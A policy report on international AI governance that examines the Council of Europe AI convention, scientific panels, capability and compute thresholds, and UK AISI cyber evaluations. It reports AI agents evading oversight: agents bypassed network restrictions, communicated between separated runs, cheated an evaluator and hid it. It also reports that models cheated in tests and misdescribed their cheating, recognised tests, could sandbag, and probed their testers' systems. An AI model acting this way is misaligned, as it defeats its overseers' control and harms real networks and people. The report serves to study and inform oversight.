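The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. Only the EU has ratified it so far, and the EU is not a member, so all three are still missing. They would probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom, because no EU country has signed separately. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely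 under the Trump administration.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, notes that under the law of treaties a signatory must not act to defeat a treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies. The article cites international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal of what governments support. Signing earns a government some credit and requires little of it, while ratifying would bring parliamentary votes, possibly new laws, and a forum where other states could question its implementation.

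### What the treaty leaves out

The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the rules, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

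The United States is the main reason this choice exists. The EU wanted the rules to cover private companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, since Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them. Companies had little reason to object to the result, and their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft.

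The two sides swapped roles on national security. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join while exempting their security services. EU governments, which were insisting on keeping national security out of the AI Act, gave the European Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The final text does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, and it excludes national defence altogether. A government that learned of a model with strong offensive cyber capabilities could therefore class its work on the model as national security and not tell the other parties about it.

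Civil society groups also wanted the convention to cover early research, but governments resisted because they worried about stifling innovation. As a result, the convention does not apply to research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Medicare breach might fall within that exception, because the test reached a health portal. The convention would not cover a dangerous score from a well-sealed test, such as the laboratory's result tonight, because the test harms nobody.

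One provision does apply to research. It requires the parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI that may significantly affect rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research or in private companies. This is the convention's closest equivalent to a duty to share dangerous findings, but it is weak because each government judges what is appropriate and can pass on only what companies have told it.

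### Why it creates no capability tests

The convention requires states to mandate testing, "where appropriate", before anyone first uses a system and again after significant changes. But it prescribes no tests and creates no international team to run them. It also directs attention to a system's intended use and its possible impact on rights, so a good test of software that ranks job applicants would check for discrimination. This kind of test wouldn't involve the elicitation needed to find out whether a frontier model can break into a hospital's network, so a state could meet its testing obligations in full without ever measuring a dangerous capability.

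The Council of Europe has developed a voluntary method for these rights assessments, known as HUDERIA. Hoxtell reports that a training course on it in June 2025 attracted about 100 participants from 30 countries. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they regard as incompatible with human rights. This could in theory stop something dangerous, but each state decides alone, and the decision applies only to uses of AI, so a model that nobody has put to use yet would not be covered.

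Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will oversee it, supported by Council of Europe staff. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, help settle disputes and propose amendments. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each state must report to the conference on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies. If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the first reports might not arrive until 2029. The conference will have no power to inspect laboratories, demand access to models or penalise states. It may also be short of money, because the Council of Europe's budget has been tighter since it expelled Russia in 2022.

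### The five frameworks and the six conditions

The ratings below are generous because they count general work on AI policy, even when it is unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

| | OECD principles | G20 principles | UNESCO Recommendation | G7 code | Council of Europe convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legally binding | No | No | No | No | Once in force |
| Lasting mandate | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Once in force |
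| Permanent staff and funds | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Right of access | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agreed method | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Duty to report | Partly | No | Partly | No | Once in force |
| Agreed response | No | No | No | No | No |

UNESCO and the G7 get a "partly" for method because UNESCO has an agreed questionnaire for countries and the G7 has one for companies, but neither questionnaire measures a model. If the ratings counted only work on dangerous capabilities, only the G7 code would keep much of its rating, and reporting under that code is voluntary.

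### Does soft law harden?

Supporters of these frameworks often argue that binding law follows soft law. Governments that would refuse a treaty will accept a voluntary text, because they can later ignore it with few consequences. Officials then borrow its terms for national laws, and companies get used to following it. When an accident makes a treaty politically possible, the negotiators already have most of the wording.

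Nuclear safety provides the best example. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a country should tell its neighbours about a radioactive release. After the Chernobyl accident the following year, negotiators used the guidelines as a starting point for the convention on early notification, which is a large part of why they finished it so quickly.

In AI, the clearest case is the OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in November 2023, which the Council of Europe's convention repeats almost word for word. The OECD says the EU, the United States and the United Nations also use the definition. Industry representatives in the treaty negotiations had pushed for the OECD's wording, mainly to avoid conflicting rules. A shared definition is useful because a treaty needs to define what it covers. But accepting a definition requires almost nothing of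 a government, so it's weak evidence that governments will go on to accept inspections.

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is the best counterexample to the argument. In November 2002, 93 countries signed up to this voluntary code, which asks them to announce missile and space launches in advance and describe their programmes once a year. More than 140 countries now take part, but twenty-four years later the code is still voluntary, and China, Iran and North Korea have never joined.

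The two cases probably turned out differently because they involved different kinds of disclosure. Warning the neighbours about a reactor accident embarrasses a government, but radiation detectors abroad will expose the accident anyway. A government that is open about its missiles can lose a military advantage. Frontier AI involves both kinds of disclosure. A duty to report incidents like the Medicare breach looks like a fairly good candidate for a binding rule, especially since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic opposes one. A right for foreigners to test unreleased models is much closer to the missile case.

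A text may also lose content as it becomes binding. The G7 code lists biological weapons and offensive cyber capabilities, but it is voluntary. The convention, which will bind its parties, mentions neither and lets them leave out the companies and security agencies most likely to be involved. Many EU governments, including Germany's and France's, thought that wide membership mattered more than an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious one because the AI Act already bound them at home. Civil society groups warned that the result would be little more than a declaration of principles.

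The preamble describes the convention as a framework that further instruments may supplement, and the Council of Europe has added two protocols to its 2001 convention on cybercrime. A protocol on frontier models is therefore legally possible. Amending the convention itself would be harder, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

More than seven years after the OECD adopted its AI principles, no global or Europe-wide AI treaty is in force. In 2019, the best public language models struggled to keep a story consistent for a page. By July 2026, an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Soft law may well become binding eventually, but the argument that it will gives little reason to expect this to happen nearly as fast as AI capabilities are advancing.

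### What the frameworks were built for

Defenders of these bodies reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that nobody designed them to test frontier models. The OECD deals with economic policy, and it wrote its principles to encourage innovation and trust in AI. UNESCO works on education, science and culture. The purpose of the Council of Europe's convention, set out in its first article, is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise stresses that the treaty makes sense only as a product of the organisation that negotiated it.

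On those terms, the frameworks have had some success. They give governments with little experience of AI a starting point for their own laws, and companies face fewer conflicting definitions. Hoxtell suggests that a judge could use the convention to stop an AI system from replacing human decisions in ways that undermine people's rights. That matters more to someone whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a benefit than a model's score on a hacking test does. Little is lost because UNESCO doesn't run cyber evaluations, since it would probably be bad at them.

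The reply is less convincing for the G7 code, which is aimed at advanced models and lists the dangers by name. The G7 could have asked the OECD to check the companies' answers, or at least to require test results, but did neither. The Council of Europe's human rights mandate also doesn't explain why the convention lets states exempt national security. The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council, regularly rules on secret surveillance by intelligence agencies, so governments could have covered security in the convention but chose not to.

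The reply also implies that the gap exists. If these bodies were never meant to find and measure dangerous capabilities, some other body has to do it, and governments shouldn't count the five frameworks as progress towards that. That mistake is easy to make when a Council of Europe leaflet presents the convention, which has one ratification, as "a global framework in place".

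## Identifying dangerous capabilities: scientific panels and thresholds

Identifying dangerous capabilities requires deciding which capabilities count as dangerous and then detecting when a model acquires one. Experts can decide which ones count publicly and years in advance, for example by working out what kind of help would enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. Detecting a capability requires evidence about the particular model, most of which is usually held by its developer.

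International work has so far focused mainly on deciding which AI capabilities are dangerous. Two groups of scientists assess the dangers of AI for governments. Companies, campaigners and lawmakers have also tried to set thresholds that would flag a model for closer attention.

### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments asked for a shared review of the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the review, called the International AI Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. According to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026), the British government commissioned the report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, hosts its secretariat.

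More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the published list includes China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the text. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, leaves out bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, which makes it more useful than the first for identifying dangerous capabilities. On cyberattacks, it cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. On loss of control, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

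Their account of biological weapons shows how hard identification can be. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. Acting without proof seems right when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it leaves governments not knowing how dangerous the models were.

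Much of the report concerns what outsiders can't find out. Developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Researchers have found that filtering training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, so a description of the data would be evidence of what the model can do. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their intellectual property and security. But outside scientists can't get around it by building a comparable model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than any they have released.

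Developers don't fully know what their models can do either. Bengio and his co-authors note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The other assessment is based on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025 without a vote, so governments did not have to take individual positions.

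The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly had confirmed the members by 20 February 2026, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). They come from 37 countries and include two Americans and two Chinese. Bengio is co-chair, so he leads both assessments. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

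The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year, and it can add briefs on particular topics. The UN does not review or approve its findings, so the panel can work much faster than the UN's climate panel, but governments can also disown the findings more easily.

The panel is backed by a General Assembly resolution, but its funding and future are not fully secure. Its secretariat has to run on existing UN resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. During its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel, before the first members have finished their terms.

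The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, and human rights. The resolution limits the Dialogue to two days a year, after which the two co-chairs produce a summary. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the panel's next annual report will inform it. The co-chairs of that session must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. This consultation is the closest the process comes to a negotiation, and the resolution does not require it to cover dangerous capabilities.

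### What the UN panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans to release its first full report in 2027. Most of the preliminary report covers topics such as jobs, health, languages and children's safety. Its most detailed passage on a dangerous capability describes recent advances in cyberattack skills that culminated in Anthropic's Mythos model.

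Within a few weeks of testing, new AI models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

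There is much less evidence on biology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop engineered pathogens, but it lists the extent of the risk among the questions it can't yet answer with confidence. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, and the panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces.

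Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This requirement makes the findings hard to dismiss, but scientists are least likely to agree about newly emerged capabilities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI moved faster with its first brief, published on 21 September 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is about the Hugging Face break-in. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The brief notes that no human directed the individual steps. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

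The UN panel's main contribution to identification is explaining when greater ability makes AI more dangerous. A better model makes fewer mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge. But the panel argues, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, that better planning makes things worse when an agent is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its users want. A test of capability alone covers only one of the three conditions Bengio named for losing control, which are a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

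The two groups that Bengio leads define loss of control differently. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face break-in arguably meets the UN definition, because the agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but it doesn't meet the Safety Report's, because OpenAI did stop them. Governments that wanted loss of control to trigger some duty would first have to settle on a definition.

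### Neither group can demand data

Neither group can make a developer hand over unpublished results. The Safety Report has no legal powers. Under the resolution, the UN panel synthesises and analyses "existing research" and may consult outside experts informally, but no company or government has to answer its questions. For the Hugging Face brief, the panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluation group METR, and wider research.

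The panel found that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. It also pointed out in September that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for collecting incident reports internationally, but nobody is required to send them to the panel.

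### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold turns a general worry into a question about a particular model. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) quotes this wording in support of its own campaign.

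Many companies followed through, at least on paper. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The strength of these frameworks is that they address dangerous capabilities directly and attach a response to them, as OpenAI's does with its "Critical" rating.

But each company writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether a model has crossed them. The UN panel found no standardised evaluation or external verification behind the thresholds. The results are also hard to compare. In 2025 Anthropic placed its newest models at medium risk of biological misuse and OpenAI placed its own at high risk, according to the Global Call's organisers. The labels don't show whether OpenAI's models were more dangerous or OpenAI was more cautious.

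### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call was an attempt to replace the companies' thresholds with limits agreed between governments. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the campaign at the UN in September 2025 and manage it. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

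A red line is stricter than most capability thresholds, because crossing it is forbidden rather than a reason for more safeguards. The campaign does not endorse any particular list, but it gives examples. Governments could prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
- the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
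- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- systems that nobody can shut down immediately once humans lose meaningful control of them.

Other examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A government can ban that without knowing much about a model's abilities. The four examples above are harder to apply because somebody must first establish what the model can do, and people can easily disagree about what "help" and "significantly" mean.

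The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months and report that the same six areas of risk came up every time, including biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This suggests that people who attend such workshops broadly agree on which risks to worry about, but it's weaker evidence that governments would agree on where to set the thresholds.

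In early December 2026, there was no sign of an agreement. The campaign's own plan was more modest than its headline demand. By the end of the year, it hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. It also suggested that the UN panel publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. The panel's July list of topics for future briefs is open-ended and includes the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not red lines. Bengio and Ressa both signed the Global Call, so a government that dislikes red lines might accuse them of using the panel to promote a policy, even though the panel is supposed to be non-prescriptive.

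### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation in a model's training as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Joe Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report to the US government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

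Anyone can estimate a model's training computation if they know the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, this gives:

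6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 12 times the EU threshold and 20% above California's. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so 50,000 of them would need about 69 days. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities, and a regulator can roughly check the answer against the number of chips and the electricity bill.

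### Why computation is only a stand-in

Small changes can move a model across the threshold with little effect on its abilities. If the developer in the example used 30 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold. The model would probably be slightly less capable, but it could still cause harm.

Distillation is a bigger problem. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to generate text and then trains a smaller model, the student, on that text. If the 500-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens and the student has 30 billion parameters, training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what training the teacher took. The AI Act also counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data. This takes about two operations per teacher parameter for each token, which adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP here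 and still leaves the student below the threshold.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Same model, less text | 500 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Distilled student, including generated text | 30 billion | 5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

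A small model trained on text generated by a larger one rarely matches it on every task, but it can come close on the tasks that the text covers. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek further trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The resulting model beat o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, on several mathematics and coding tests. Someone could use the same method to make a small model good at finding software flaws.

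A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses when people run it. Bengio and his co-authors found that recent gains had increasingly come from this added computation and from refinements after initial training, rather than from larger models alone. The 500-billion-parameter model needs about 10^15 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If a user lets it work through a million tokens of intermediate steps first, it uses about 1,000 times as much computation and can solve harder problems, but its training compute is still 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

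Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each independent try, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A model that looked safe in a low-budget test could be dangerous in the hands of someone with a larger budget, even if the model is unchanged.

Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine closely, since most frontier models take enormous amounts of computation. They also spare small developers from rules aimed at a handful of companies. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, which could cover a distilled model. But the Commission would first have to find out what the model can do, and the compute threshold was meant to spare regulators that work.

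### Who learns of a danger first

International institutions are probably stronger for identifying dangerous capabilities than for measuring or controlling them. The UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, a secretariat and a duty to report every year, so it at least partly meets three of the six conditions for an institutionalised process. Its members include scientists from both countries that build most frontier models. The Safety Report provides a second assessment that focuses more on severe risks. No UN body has a comparable mandate to test or restrict models.

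Scientists who rely on published work learn of a danger only after the developer does. Anthropic published its findings on Mythos on 7 April 2026, and the UN panel's report followed 12 weeks later. The Safety Report, published in February, covered only evidence published before December 2025, so it did not cover Mythos. In the Hugging Face case, the agents compromised the company's systems between 11 and 13 July and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The panel's brief came out nine weeks after that, which is quick for a UN body.

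These delays matter little when deciding what counts as dangerous. Scientists had warned about AI cyberattacks well before Mythos, and a government that took the warnings seriously had time to start securing its networks. The panel says most countries have no experts of their own on frontier models, and a shared account of the danger helps them too.

For noticing that a particular model has become dangerous, the objection seems to me decisive.

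Nobody outside a company can test a model that the company keeps on its own computers, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere directly. If an American laboratory's unreleased model broke into well-defended networks in a test tonight and the laboratory published nothing, neither group of scientists would have any results to review. California's law would probably cover the model because of its compute threshold, regardless of what the test found.

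## Measuring capabilities: national institutes and their joint tests

Scientific panels rely on others' test results. For frontier models, these usually come from the developer, a private evaluation firm or one of a few government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed.

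### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who or what might do harm and how. For AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, the threat is an AI agent that takes over a well-defended company's systems without human help. AISI did not measure how much the same models could help a human attacker, a different threat that would need a different test.

Testers next design a task whose result they can check. AISI has a set of 95 short cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, but strong models now pass most of them. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A short task also tests only one or two skills, while a real attack can take dozens of steps. These limitations led AISI to build simulated networks called cyber ranges, according to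 its talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. In one of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The range's designers planted the weaknesses that make the attack possible.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started with a network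 connection but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

Testers also need the right kind of access to the model. AISI tested versions of the Astra models without their usual safeguards, and only OpenAI could provide those versions. With the safeguards on, AISI could not have told whether a model was refusing to attack or was unable to.

Elicitation depends heavily on how much computation the testers allow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Many evaluations have far lower limits. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise that normally stopped each attempt at a hacking task after 2.5 million tokens. That limit would have ended the median Astra run about 3% of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a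 failure.

The token limit was reasonable for the models in that exercise, since doubling it produced almost no extra successes. This was because the model that used the most tokens mostly wasted them. But when AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, performance was still rising at a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep rising beyond that. Testers can therefore underestimate newer models if they keep a limit that was adequate for older ones.

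Models behave somewhat randomly, so testers run the same task several times. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Scoring was fairly simple in this test, because a model either gets the administrator's credential or doesn't. But testers also have to check how it got the credential. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, and it uses an automated monitor to check each run for both. It has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Asking the models instead of reading the logs is unreliable, because when AISI asked them whether they had cheated, they described their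 actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The last step is to work out what the result means outside the test. Several things made Zero Energy easier than a real network:

- Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation.
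- The systems did not have security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The setup error matters most because it changed what the test measured. AISI meant the models to start outside the company's defences, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting past the outer defences. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

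Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed. These views are compatible because the test network was easier to attack than many real ones, and the models may not have reached their limit on it.

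A government would still have to decide whether the result crosses a capability threshold. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Zero Energy comes close to fitting that description if a network that nobody is monitoring counts as hardened, and OpenAI decides whether it does.

### Why a negative result is weak

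Success on a test shows that a model can do something, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, even if the test is a good one.

Suppose a model fails in 10 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 10 failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

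(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could plausibly fail all 10 attempts. Testers can narrow the range by running more attempts:

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Successes are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which by the same method rules out a true success rate below about 78%, though only for this network and these conditions.

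A negative test result can quickly become outdated. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it when the institute tested GPT-5.5. In later testing, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A government that had relied on the earlier result to judge models safe would have had little time to correct the mistake.

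AISI, at least, can afford extra runs. At $168 each, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000. But extra runs help only if the test itself works, because they repeat any fault in it. In the 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the simulated machines, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were.

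### Why two evaluators can disagree

In September 2026, the evaluation firm Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which concluded from the firm's own tests that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in all 11 attempts.

Both could be right. They used different targets, and evaluators have no agreed definition of "hardened". AISI's setup error also helped the model. Irregular scored the model at 100% for simulated network attacks but only 52% for evading detection, a skill that matters less on a network without a security team. A minister who received both summaries would need someone to explain why they differ.

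The 2025 exercise gives an idea of how large such differences can be. British, Australian and EU testers ran two openly available models on two public sets of hacking tasks, with 10 attempts at each task, and varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall. Changing the randomness of the output affected one model but not the other. The choice of tasks mattered most. One of the models solved 67.5% of one set and 10.5% of the other, so two institutes that agreed on everything except the tasks could have reported success rates that differed by a factor of more than six.

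Testers also disagree when they score how a model behaves, because there is often no single right answer. In one case, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. The human reviewers failed it for having started, while some of the AI models used as judges passed it because it hadn't finished. National law can also affect scoring. In an earlier exercise, testers asked models for help infringing copyright, including that of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

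### When models recognise a test

In the 2025 exercise, agents recognized that they were being tested at least seven times in English alone, a behavior that Bengio and his co-authors also noted. One agent was told to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American Social Security number. It did so, but described the task as a demonstration with a fictional character. Unrealistic tools made many, but not all, of the tests recognizable.

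Agents can also find out a lot about who is testing them. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Tests of behaviour have a serious problem if models can tell they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. A model that recognises such a test might behave better than it would in a real laboratory, or it might behave worse because it treats the situation as fiction. Either way, its score is a poor guide to what it will do in use.

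A model that can tell it is being tested distorts a capability test only if it then holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research, reports that models could sandbag when prompted to. As of December 2025, several generations of models ago, AISI had found no evidence of models sandbagging spontaneously. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

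If a model did hold back, the statistics above would be useless, because they assume that every attempt is a real one. 300 failures would be no better evidence than 10 that the model lacks an ability. Successes would still count as evidence, because a model can't take over a network in a test unless it is able to. As models get better at recognising tests, evaluators will therefore find it harder to show that a model is safe, though they can still show that one is dangerous.

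More realistic tests would help, but they can be more dangerous to run. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In another case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and a model responded by trying to reach the institute's own systems through code it ran on an outside service. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. The Medicare breach also began in a test, so a body that evaluates dangerous models has to be good at containing them.

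### The Network's joint tests

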